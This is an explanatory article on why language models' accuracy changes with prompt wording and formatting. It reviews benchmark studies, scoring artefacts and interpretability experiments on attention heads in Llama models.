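# Why language models are sensitive to prompt wording: shared task representations and surface-form explanations

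## Prompt sensitivity and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's output or accuracy when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing the task.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) collected everyday cases by having language models write nine rewordings of each of 11,469 trivia questions. One question asked which American actor and comedian, famous as Newman in *Seinfeld*, also stars in *The Exes*. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, correctly answered Wayne Knight. When a rewording asked for the name of the American actor who played Newman and appears in *The Exes*, the model replied "Jerry Seinfeld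 co-star", which describes Knight without naming him.

In a less clear-cut pair from the same dataset, Llama 3.1 correctly answered Khartoum when asked in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, but failed when "geographical location" replaced "city". A location need not be a city, so the reworded question is arguably vaguer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a workable test for such cases: a change preserves meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt loses no information that the answer requires. The Nile rewording passes only if the answer does not require knowing that the place is a city. Some of what is called prompt sensitivity is probably a model responding to a small but real difference in what the question asks.

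### Two prompting styles, four kinds of change

The study at the centre of this subject is by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. It compares two common ways of posing a task. An instruction-based prompt describes the task in words. An example-based prompt shows the task through pairs of inputs and outputs and leaves the last output blank; researchers also call this few-shot prompting, and each pair is a "shot". Here are two of the tasks in both styles:

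| Task | Instruction-based prompt | Example-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The antonym of push is | narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push: |
| Country and capital | The capital city of Japan is | England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: |

The two styles give the model slightly different information. The instruction states the relation between Japan and the answer, but the examples only imply it, and London and Seoul fit "largest city" as well as "capital".

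Switching from one style to the other is the most drastic change researchers study. A milder change is rewording an instruction, for example from "Give me the antonym of the following word" to "What word is the opposite of the word in the question?" When a prompt uses examples, researchers can vary which pairs appear, how many, and in what order. They can also keep all the words and change only the formatting, such as punctuation, capital letters, spacing or numbering.

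Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of formatting in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a small grammar in which each field of a prompt has a label (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. They then varied the separators, the capitalisation of the labels, the gaps between fields and the style of list numbering. For each task, they kept the choice and order of the examples fixed, so differences in accuracy could not come from the examples.

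A model can be stable under one kind of prompt change and erratic under another. Romanou and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Adding stray characters such as spaces, quotation marks or newlines around the prompt produced an average gap of 21.6 points between the best and worst variants. Paraphrasing produced a gap of 3.2 points. They caution that another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

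### Measuring the effect

Sclar and colleagues define performance spread as the highest accuracy minus the lowest accuracy over a set of equivalent prompts. If five wordings of a hypothetical task score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80%, the spread is 80 − 20 = 60 points. Accuracy can also be compared as a ratio, and here the best wording is 80 / 20 = 4 times as accurate as the worst. Wordings that score 5% and 20% have the same ratio, but their spread is only 15 points.

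Sclar and colleagues found that the performance of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, differed by up to 76 points between prompt formats that a person would treat as interchangeable. The median spread over ten formats was much smaller, at 7.5 points, across their 53 tasks, several models and different numbers of examples.

The spread, or gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, depends on how many prompts are tried. Testing an eleventh format can widen the spread but never shrink it, so Sclar and colleagues treat their ten-format figures as lower bounds. Sampling noise, however, tends to inflate the measured spread. If five wordings all had a true accuracy of 50% and each were tested on 500 fresh questions, noise alone would produce an average spread of about 5 points. A small spread from a small test may therefore be due entirely to chance.

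There is a blind spot too. Imagine two wordings that each score 50%, where the first gets one half of the questions right and the second gets the other half. The spread is zero, yet every single question changes from right to wrong or back. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks generally: an overall accuracy figure can hide answers that are unstable across paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues get round it by working question by question. They score each answer 1 or 0 and split the variance of those scores into two parts:

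total variance = variance between questions + variance within questions across prompts

Their measure of brittleness is the within-question share. In the imagined case, every question has an average score of one half, so the between-question part is zero and brittleness is 100%.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 open models and concluded that larger scale reduces prompt sensitivity, as do supervised fine-tuning (further training on example responses), few-shot examples and dense architectures, which use all of their parameters for every token. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found no reliable relation between size and spread among ten models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. Both results can be right, because ten models in a narrow range of sizes are a weak test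 of a trend, and because Qin and colleagues measured changes in the components of a model's output score, while Karmakar and Chatterjee measured accuracy. Sclar and colleagues found that spread persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning, though any of these may still have reduced it.

In the central study, Yang and colleagues set out to explain why Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving antonyms depends on the prompt. They asked the model for the antonyms of the same set of words, using several instruction wordings and several example-based prompts, and accuracy differed by up to a factor of 4 between prompts. The model could therefore find many antonyms that it failed to give under the worse prompts.

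The factor of 4 measures the combined effect of several prompt choices, not the effect of swapping one word for a synonym. The comparison includes both prompting styles and different numbers of examples, and a prompt with more examples contains more information about the task. The instructions also vary in more than vocabulary. Of the six antonym templates that Yang and colleagues list, one is a sentence to complete ("The antonym of push is") and five put the word into a question-and-answer layout. One of those five uses the rarer term "antithesis".

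### From a prompt to the next word

Explaining such gaps requires some knowledge of what happens between the prompt and the answer. A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each revise them. The vector for one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

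After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities. The program takes one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This process is called next-token prediction. A model "knows" that Tokyo is the capital of Japan in the mechanical sense that it gives "Tokyo" a high probability as the token after "The capital city of Japan is".

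When a language model runs, it uses only its trained weights and the tokens of the prompt, so it receives a question only through the prompt's wording. Two phrasings of the same question enter the model as different sequences of vectors, and the model's layers must compute what the two sequences have in common for the model to treat them alike.

Each layer has two parts, a multilayer perceptron and attention. The multilayer perceptron processes each token position separately. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the state at the final "is" can include information from "capital" and "Japan". Attention consists of many attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned rule for which positions to draw on and what information to move. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 heads, which researchers label by layer and number, so L16 H25 is head 25 in layer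 16.

The heads combine by simple addition. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) writes a layer's attention output as the sum of the outputs of its heads, and *Weight Patching* (2026) describes how each head adds its contribution to a shared running state, the residual stream:

state after attention = state before + output of head 1 + output of head 2 + …

Each attention head's output is one term in a sum, so a researcher can use the logit lens to examine a single term, or activation patching to replace it and leave the others alone.

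### The logit lens

The logit lens is a method that projects an internal vector onto the vocabulary to see which words it favours. ("Logits" are the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities.) In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the model's normal last step is

probabilities = softmax(LN(*h*) × *W*)

where *h* is the hidden state after the last layer, LN is a rescaling step, *W* is the unembedding matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same formula to an *h* from an earlier layer.

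A researcher runs the model on the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" and saves the hidden state at the last position, "is", after one layer, such as layer 16. She applies the rescaling and the unembedding to that state as though layer 16 were the last, ranks the vocabulary by the resulting scores, and repeats this for the other layers. The top-ranked words from early layers often have no visible connection to the question, while later layers converge on the answer. The words from the layers in between can be informative. Lincroft and colleagues found that, in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the state at "Tower" after layer 20 gave "France" the highest score and "Paris" the third highest.

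Yang and colleagues decoded the output of a single head, L16 H25 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the same way. For the Japan prompt, the top words included "cities", "towns" and the Chinese word for city. The example-based prompt with England and Korea gave nearly the same list, and "Tokyo" was not among the top words for either prompt. The head's output matches the kind of thing the prompt asks for, and Yang and colleagues call such heads lexical task heads.

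"Lexical" has two senses here. Lexical variation is a difference in wording between prompts, such as "antonym" in one and "opposite" in another. A lexical task representation is activity inside the model that encodes which task to perform and happens to decode into words naming the task. These words need not appear in the prompt. For example, the prompt with England, Korea and Japan does not contain "city".

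Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that the lens has limits. It shows what information is present in a state but not whether the model uses it, since later layers may overwrite it. The model may also depend on information that never appears as a top-ranked word. A reading from a single head is even rougher, because the rescaling step normally acts on the whole sum rather than on one term of it. One refinement, the tuned lens, which *MicroLens* (2026) describes alongside the original, applies a separate learned correction for each layer before decoding. But no lens can show whether a head that decodes to "cities" influences the answer.

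### Activation patching

To find that out, researchers intervene. Activation patching replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from another run and measures the effect on the output. For the capital of Japan, it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The capital city of Japan is" and save the outputs of the chosen heads at the last position.
2. Run it on the bare prompt "Japan:". Nothing here asks for a capital, so the model will often continue with something else.
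3. Run it on "Japan:" again, but overwrite the outputs of those heads with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers proceed as usual.

If the third run gives "Tokyo", the saved activity was enough to make the model name the capital in that context. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was probably elsewhere.

In this simple form the experiment has an obvious hole. The saved activity comes from a prompt whose answer is Tokyo. It may contain "Tokyo" itself, and then the patch has smuggled in the answer and shown nothing about the task. Yang and colleagues therefore save each head's output from many prompts for the same task and patch in the average:

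average = (output for prompt 1 + output for prompt 2 + … + output for prompt *n*) / *n*

To see why this helps, suppose that a head's output is roughly a task part plus an answer part. The prompt about Japan gives "capital" plus "Tokyo", and the one about Peru gives "capital" plus "Lima". The task part is the same for every country, so it keeps its full strength in the average. In an average over 50 countries, the Tokyo part shrinks to a fiftieth. The bare prompt "Japan:" then receives mostly the request for a capital, and the model has to find Tokyo on its own.

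Averaging does not remove what the answers have in common. All capitals are cities, so an average over fifty of them could push the model towards city names in general without encoding a task. Yang and colleagues run a control for a related concern, that patching any activity into these heads might produce capitals. They patch in averages from a similar task, with prompts such as "The currency used in Japan is", and check whether the model still outputs capitals. They also multiply the averages by a scaling factor before patching, so their experiments test the signal's strength as well as its presence.

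### Five explanations

Yang and colleagues argue that all wordings of a task activate one shared representation of it, and that a prompt tends to fail when it activates this representation too weakly or activates a competing one. Earlier work on function vectors (internal signals that make a model perform a task) supports the opposing view that different prompts trigger different mechanisms, since instructions and examples relied on mostly separate attention heads. Razavi and colleagues hypothesize that models do well on prompts close to those they saw in training but struggle with slight departures from them. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) attributes the problem to the hidden states, which retain the wording and in which models tend to push prompts with the same meaning further apart. Scoring may also account for part of the effect. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that a program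 that read only the first character of each reply marked correct answers wrong because they opened with a word like "Let" or "First".

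## The view that much of the variation comes from scoring

A benchmark needs a rule for scoring each reply. If the rule accepts only one form of the answer, a new prompt can lower the score just by changing how the model phrases its reply. The program that marked correct answers wrong because they began with "Let" or "First" is an extreme case of this problem.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, illustrate this with a reference answer of "50 years". A model that replies "Fifty years" is right, but a program that compares strings will mark it wrong. A gentler rule, which they use for a benchmark of questions about stories, gives partial credit for shared words. It computes precision (the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply), and combines them:

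F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"Fifty years" shares one of its two words with the reference answer "50 years", so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, and the model loses half the mark for spelling out a number. If one prompt tends to elicit digits and another words, the second will look worse on such questions.

### When the right answer loses to its own synonym

Programs that score multiple-choice tests often look up the probability that the model gives to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and take the most probable option as the model's choice. This method, called log-likelihood scoring, can't fail to recognise a reply because it doesn't read one. But it has a flaw that Holtzman and colleagues named surface-form competition in 2021. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, so different ways of expressing the same answer take probability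 from each other.

Suppose a question asks what people usually park in a garage, and the options are "automobile" and "bicycle". The numbers here are invented:

| | "car" (not an option) | "automobile" | "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 60% | 1% | 5% |
| Second wording | 55% | 6% | 5% |

With the first wording, "bicycle" gets a higher probability than "automobile", and the program records an error. The second wording moves five percentage points from "car" to "automobile", and the program records a correct answer. In both cases the model gives the correct answer a total of 61%, split between "car" and "automobile". One correction is to divide each option's probability by the probability the model gives it without the question, which offsets the lower probability that rare words tend to get whatever the question is.

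Labelling the options A to D and scoring only the labels eliminates synonyms, but the format of the reply can still vary. A model may divide its probability among "B", "(B)", "Option B" and "The answer is B". If the prompt asks for a full sentence, a reply that follows the instruction starts with "The" or "I". The labels then have very small probabilities at that position, which may have little to do with the answer the model would give.

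### Marking the same models by meaning

Hua and colleagues tested how much of the measured sensitivity disappears with better scoring. They ran four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond are multiple-choice, while NarrativeQA (stories), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions) require free-form answers.

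Each benchmark has twelve prompt templates. The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions. Eight label the options with letters and four with numbers. Five of the twelve also specify how to word the reply, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the label. Some of the NarrativeQA templates go well beyond paraphrase. One is in the style of a quiz show, and another asks the model to "Whisper your reply".

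They scored the answers in two ways. The conventional way was log-likelihood scoring for the multiple-choice tests, word overlap for NarrativeQA and a mathematical answer checker for MATH. SimpleQA has no conventional rule. The alternative was to give a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question and use it to check whether the reply matched the reference answer in meaning.

The largest reported change was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. The reported range of 17 points under the judge must be an error, because twelve scores with a standard deviation that small can't span more than about 2.5 points. Qwen2 was the exception among the open models on this benchmark, with scores that varied little under either method.

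Hua and colleagues also asked whether the templates rank the models in the same order. For each pair of templates they computed Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

Here *K* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, and a complete reversal gives −1. Under log-likelihood scoring, changing the option labels from letters to numbers reversed the order of the four open models on ARC-Challenge. The averages over all pairs of templates were:

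| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama-3.1 and 3 proprietary | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the conventional figure for NarrativeQA as 0.40. Hua and colleagues also report judge correlations of 0.90 or more for all three multiple-choice tests, but those include the proprietary models. Adding clearly stronger models makes a ranking more stable under any scoring method, so the four-model figures are the fair comparison. They still show a large improvement, although the correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond means the models' order continued to depend a good deal on the template.

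On MATH, where the checker simplifies expressions and tests whether two of them are mathematically equal, the conventional method was as stable as the judge. A fixed rule is therefore fine if it recognises equivalent answers.

Hua and colleagues found the same result with an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023, so it doesn't depend on recent models having become steadier. Scoring with the judge raised the model's average accuracy from 37% to 56% and cut the standard deviation across paraphrased prompts from 14 points to 2. If the judge's scores are right, conventional scoring missed about a third of the model's correct answers.

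To check whether the judge model was too generous or erratic, three students marked 3,600 replies by hand, covering 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92 overall). Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students agreed no better with one another there. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge also left most of the figures almost unchanged. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 2 points when it marked its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini marked them.

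### Measures that accuracy spread can't replace

Better marking fixes the individual marks, but changes that cancel out across questions still leave no trace in the accuracy spread. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed PromptSensiScore, which compares the marks for each question before any averaging. For one question put in several ways,

*S* = average of |*Y*(*p*ᵢ) − *Y*(*p*ⱼ)| over all pairs of prompts

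where *Y*(*p*) is the mark under prompt *p*, either 0 or 1 for right-or-wrong questions or a quality score between 0 and 1 for open ones. PromptSensiScore is the average of *S* over all questions. For right-or-wrong marks, it is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts disagree on a randomly chosen question.

Twelve prompts for one question form 66 pairs. If the model is right under six prompts and wrong under the other six, 36 pairs disagree and *S* = 36/66 ≈ 0.55. If it is wrong under only one prompt, 11 pairs disagree and *S* = 11/66 ≈ 0.17. If the model gets only the first half of a test right under one wording and only the second half right under another, PromptSensiScore is 1. Zhuo and colleagues treat values below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness.

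The score's reliability depends on how accurately the answers are marked, so Zhuo and colleagues used another language model to extract the final answers on MATH. The score also treats all wrong answers as equal, so a model that replies "Osaka" to every version of a question about Japan's capital gets the same score as one that replies "Osaka", "Kyoto" and "Seoul" in turn.

POSIX, from Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, does without marks altogether. Take *N* prompts with the same intent, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let *y*ⱼ be the model's reply to *x*ⱼ. The sensitivity for this set of prompts is

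ψ = 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) × |log( P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) / P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ) )|

where *L*ⱼ is the length of the reply in tokens. In words: take the reply to one prompt, measure how much more or less probable it would have been after another prompt, adjust for length, and average over all pairs. POSIX is the average of ψ over a dataset.

This measure detects when a model changes from one wrong city to another, because "Osaka" will usually be less probable after a prompt that produced "Kyoto". It also detects changes in confidence when the reply stays the same. If a model replies "Tokyo" to two prompts, with a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.3 after the other, accuracy spread and PromptSensiScore are both zero, but ψ is log(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.1, using natural logarithms and treating "Tokyo" as a single token.

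POSIX has a weakness similar to the one Hua and colleagues found in conventional scoring. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that replies with the same meaning but different words can have very different probabilities, so a harmless switch from "car" to "automobile" may count as sensitivity. In one of their main results, changing the template on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, gave Llama-3-8B a score of 1.11, while paraphrasing gave 0.11. If the templates call for differently formatted replies, part of that gap may come from the model correctly following the requested format.

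Both groups found that adding a single worked example to the prompt reduces sensitivity considerably. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests on ARC-Challenge, sensitivity fell even where accuracy hardly improved. An example shows the model the task and the form the reply should take, so the finding fits both the scoring explanation and the idea that examples strengthen the model's internal representation of the task.

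### How much luck can produce

Some variation would remain even under perfect marking. If a model's true accuracy is 50% and a test has 100 questions, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

Suppose ten templates all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on its own random sample of 100 questions. The gap between the highest and lowest of ten independent scores averages about 3.1 standard errors, so the best template would score about 15 points higher than the worst by chance alone.

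Using the same questions for every template shrinks this gap, because an unusually hard sample lowers all ten scores together. The scores then differ only because of questions that some templates get right and others get wrong. For two templates with the same true accuracy, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(*q*/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions and *q* is the share that only one of the two templates gets right. With separate samples of 100 questions, this standard error is about 7 points. With 100 shared questions and 10% disagreement, it is √(0.1/100), or about 3 points, and the expected gap among ten such templates falls from 15 points to about 7.

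A deterministic test, in which the program always takes the most probable token, gives exactly the same scores when rerun on the same questions. But a template that scores 7 points higher on one set of 100 questions may still have no advantage on the next 100.

### The formatting results of 2023

The work of Sclar and colleagues on punctuation and spacing is the best-known evidence of extreme sensitivity, and chance can't explain it. With 1,000 questions per dataset, the best and worst of ten equally good formats would differ by about 5 points by chance if each format were tested on a separate sample, and by less if all were tested on the same questions. The spreads they found were sometimes many times larger. LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 points, and in a search over 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B reached 87.6 points on one task.

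One task was to say whether a passage concerned gender, profession, race or religion. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing among the four labels would give 25%, so something was systematically biasing the choice towards wrong labels under the worse format.

The variation could come from the scoring. By default, Sclar and colleagues ranked the valid answers by probability, essentially the method that was so unstable in Hua and colleagues' tests. Sclar and colleagues' other rule, which checked whether the reply began with the expected answer, produced even larger spreads. When they made single small edits, such as changing one separator, 24% of the edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points under the reply-matching rule, compared with 11% under probability ranking.

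The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points under another format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 shared questions, so the formats did change the scores.

Hua and colleagues did not rescore these tasks. Their Llama-2 result also comes from a chat model given paraphrased prompts, whereas Sclar and colleagues varied the layout of worked examples. The 2023 figures are best read as upper-end results for older models under scoring rules that later work gives good reason to distrust. Layout still mattered for the next generation, though, as the effect of stray characters on Llama-3.1-8B shows.

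### What survives better scoring

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. For average accuracy on their benchmarks, the evidence is strong. For individual questions, their own human marking points the other way. The students' verdicts were the same under all twelve templates for 73% of the questions, which leaves 27% where the model was right under some templates and wrong under others:

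| Benchmark | Model | Questions whose mark changed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 7 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 10 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 16 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 17 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 24 |

Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge shows how both results can hold. Its average accuracy barely changed between templates, yet the mark for one question in seven in the hand-marked sample changed at least once, so the changes must mostly have cancelled out. If the marks change for 27% of questions, PromptSensiScore is between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on how evenly each question's marks are divided. That range includes the 0.1 threshold for high robustness.

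Not all of these changes are due to wording. The MATH templates also used different worked examples, and a model that is guessing on a hard GPQA question can change its answer for almost any reason. Zhuo and colleagues found that models were less sensitive to rewording when they were more confident in their answers. But the 73% includes questions that the model got wrong every time, and the marks would not show any changes from one wrong answer to another.

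Judge models can be sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini chose the better of two answers under two versions of the judging instructions. GPT-4o-mini's usual preference stayed the same on only 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on only 7. Hua and colleagues' judge compared replies with reference answers, which is easier than choosing between two open-ended answers, and its agreement with human markers suggests that it did this well. On tasks without a reference answer, a judge may add as much variation as it removes.

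No one has yet properly tested whether scoring explains the factor-of-4 difference that Yang and colleagues studied. Hua and colleagues compared templates within a benchmark, but did not compare instructions with examples. Yang and colleagues' 17 tasks mostly call for a word or a short name, and their formal account treats the model's output as the prediction of the next token. This works for a prompt like "The antonym of push is", where the answer should follow immediately. After a prompt in question-and-answer format, a model may instead start a full sentence, which a check of the next token would count as wrong.

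Their templates suggest that answers were scored literally. Five of the six templates for naming a person's occupation ask for lower case, which makes most sense if a capital letter could lower the score. Antonyms and synonyms are also hard to score literally. For example, "wide" and "broad" are both opposites of "narrow", and a rule that accepts only one would penalise a prompt that tends to produce the other. Some templates also give more help than others. Five of the six for musicians list the four possible instruments, and the sixth lists none.

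Some answers would be wrong even with better scoring, as when a prompt with a misleading example led the model to name "America" instead of "Dodge" as the maker of a car. But every pair in an example-based prompt shows a bare answer in the expected form, so these prompts could score higher partly because they stop the model from writing sentences. Letting the model finish its replies and scoring them by meaning would show how much of the factor-of-4 difference remains.

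## Attention heads that name the task

Better scoring can shrink the gap between a good prompt and a bad one, but it doesn't explain how a model gets from either prompt to the answer. "The capital city of Japan is" shares almost no words with a list of other countries and their capitals, yet both can lead to "Tokyo". Yang and colleagues argue that the model uses largely the same components for both styles of prompt. Their main evidence comes from the lexical task heads, which decode to words for the task.

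An earlier paper, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), took a hidden state, called a task vector, from a prompt with worked examples and used it to make the model perform the same task on a new input. It also listed the twenty tokens that a task vector ranked highest. In LLaMA 7B, fifty task vectors for the same task, each from different examples, formed a distinct cluster. However, all of these vectors came from examples, and a hidden state sums the outputs of all earlier components. Yang and colleagues examined heads one at a time and compared examples with instructions.

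### What counts as a lexical task head

The test for a single prompt uses the logit lens to decode a head's output at the last token position. If at least one of the ten highest-ranked tokens is on a list of words that describe the task, the head is a lexical task head for that prompt. The list for capitals has "city", "cities", "capital" and "capitals", with variants in spacing and capitalisation. The list for antonyms has "opposite", "opposing", "reverse" and the Chinese character 反.

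A head might pass this test once by luck, so there is also a condition on the whole prompting style:

(prompts where at least *n* of the top *k* tokens are on the list) / (all prompts in the style) ≥ *p*

Yang and colleagues set *n* = 1, *k* = 10 and *p* = 10%. A head would therefore have to produce a listed word on at least 20 of 200 instruction-based prompts for capitals.

They used 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eight of their 17 tasks require the model to give a fact, such as the maker of a product or the sport an athlete plays. Three are translations from English into French, German or Spanish. Four require an antonym, synonym, plural or past tense, and two require the next or previous item in a sequence. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

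Head L16 H25, which decodes to "cities" for both styles of the capitals task, is halfway up this 32-layer model. Its output changes with the task:

| Prompt | Among the top words from L16 H25 |
|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | cities, towns |
| The company that produces Mini E is | companies, firms |
| The country where Band-e Amir National Park is located is | countries, nations |
| Five places or organisations paired with their countries, then "Nizampatnam:" | countries, nations, places |
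| The instrument Tom Fletcher plays is the | instruments, alongside unrelated pieces such as "azzi" and "pillar" |

In all these cases, the words describe the kind of answer needed but don't fully specify the task. For example, "cities" would fit equally well if the task were to name Japan's largest port. Similarly, for translation, L24 H3 decodes to "French", "German" or "Spanish" according to the target language, under both prompting styles, but not to words about translating.

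Other heads come closer to describing the relation between input and answer. L13 H22 gives "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms, and "multiple" when the examples turn singular nouns into plurals.

### How much the two styles share

For each task, Yang and colleagues collected one set of lexical task heads from instruction-based prompts and another from example-based prompts, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads appeared in both sets. The researchers trace many of the model's failures to weaker activity in lexical task heads.

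This is far more than chance would produce. If 30 of the model's 1,024 heads were chosen at random for each style, we would expect about one (30 × 30 / 1,024) to be in both sets. But the exact percentage depends on the denominator. Suppose instructions yield 12 heads, examples yield 10, and 8 are in both sets. The overlap is then 80% of the smaller set, 67% of the larger one and 57% of all the heads found. Yang and colleagues describe their figure only as the share of heads that overlap, so it is safer to read it as "most" than to compare it closely with percentages from other studies.

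If the same heads appeared for every task, we would learn little about the task from finding them under both styles. As a stricter test, Yang and colleagues compared every task under instructions with every task under examples. Unrelated tasks, such as translating a word and recalling a fact, often used distinct sets of heads. Different kinds of factual recall shared many heads.

Some of that overlap between related tasks follows from the definition. The lists for "which country is this park in?" and "which country is this landmark in?" are almost identical, so a head that decodes to "country" can qualify for both. Shared words can't explain the link between capitals and producers, whose lists have none in common. L16 H25 qualifies for both tasks because its output changes from "cities" for capitals to "companies" for producers. Counting heads alone ignores this change, so it would overstate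 how similar the two tasks are inside the model.

Yang and colleagues also found overlap in the retrieval heads, which they identify using the same thresholds but with the correct answer in place of the list of task words. For the Japan prompts, a retrieval head is one that decodes to "Tokyo". This overlap is less surprising, since both prompts have the same answer and the model has to produce it somewhere. The overlap in lexical task heads is more interesting because the output doesn't require the model to represent "cities" on the way to "Tokyo".

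The finding applies only to heads that name the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) identified heads by their causal effect on performance, not by whether they name the task, and found mostly different heads for instructions and examples.

### Moving the signal between prompts

Two prompts can use the same head for different purposes, so Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads' outputs are interchangeable. They patched scaled averages of these outputs into bare prompts such as "Japan:", changing only whether the averages came from one of several instruction templates or from a set of example-based prompts. If later layers could use the signal from instructions but not the one from examples, accuracy would rise only with the instruction averages.

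Accuracy rose by similar amounts with both. The test also worked whether Yang and colleagues found the heads through instructions, as they did for five models, or through examples, as they did for three.

In the control, averages from currency prompts did not have the same effect on naming capitals, even though the two tasks share some lexical task heads. The effect therefore depends on the content of the signal as well as the choice of heads. A further check would be whether the currency averages make the model answer "yen", which would be stronger evidence that these heads help determine which task the model performs.

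Patching recovered between about 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. For example, if a full prompt scored 80% and the bare prompt scored zero, a patched score of 8% would be a 10% recovery. Yang and colleagues accept that lexical task heads are only part of the mechanism, and the heads must be a small part of it for tasks where patching recovered little.

The scaling factor also calls for some caution, because large values may produce states that no ordinary prompt would. A factor of 1 gives the heads their usual average output. In a separate test on programming, a very large factor made the model repeat the word "Python". The similarity between the two sources is good evidence of a common signal, but the accuracy reached with a high factor doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on that signal.

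Averaging also doesn't rule out a signal that means only "name a city". That signal might be enough to produce "Tokyo" for Japan, because Tokyo is the most prominent Japanese city. Australia would be a better test. If the patched signal means "capital", the bare prompt "Australia:" should lead to Canberra, but if it means "city", Sydney is more likely. The words that L16 H25 favours would fit either result.

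### Could the heads be copying the prompt?

Instructions usually contain words that name the task. For example, "The capital city of Japan is" contains "capital" and "city", which are both on the list, so a head that only copied words from earlier in the prompt could pass the test.

Some heads seem to just copy words from the prompt. For "The antonym of push is", L25 H12 and L26 H29 decode to "Ant", "ant" and "ANT", which are spellings of the first piece of "antonym". These outputs don't count because the list for antonyms doesn't include "ant". The list for capitals doesn't exclude copying in this way, so L23 H6 counts when it decodes to "capital" in several spellings for an instruction that contains that word.

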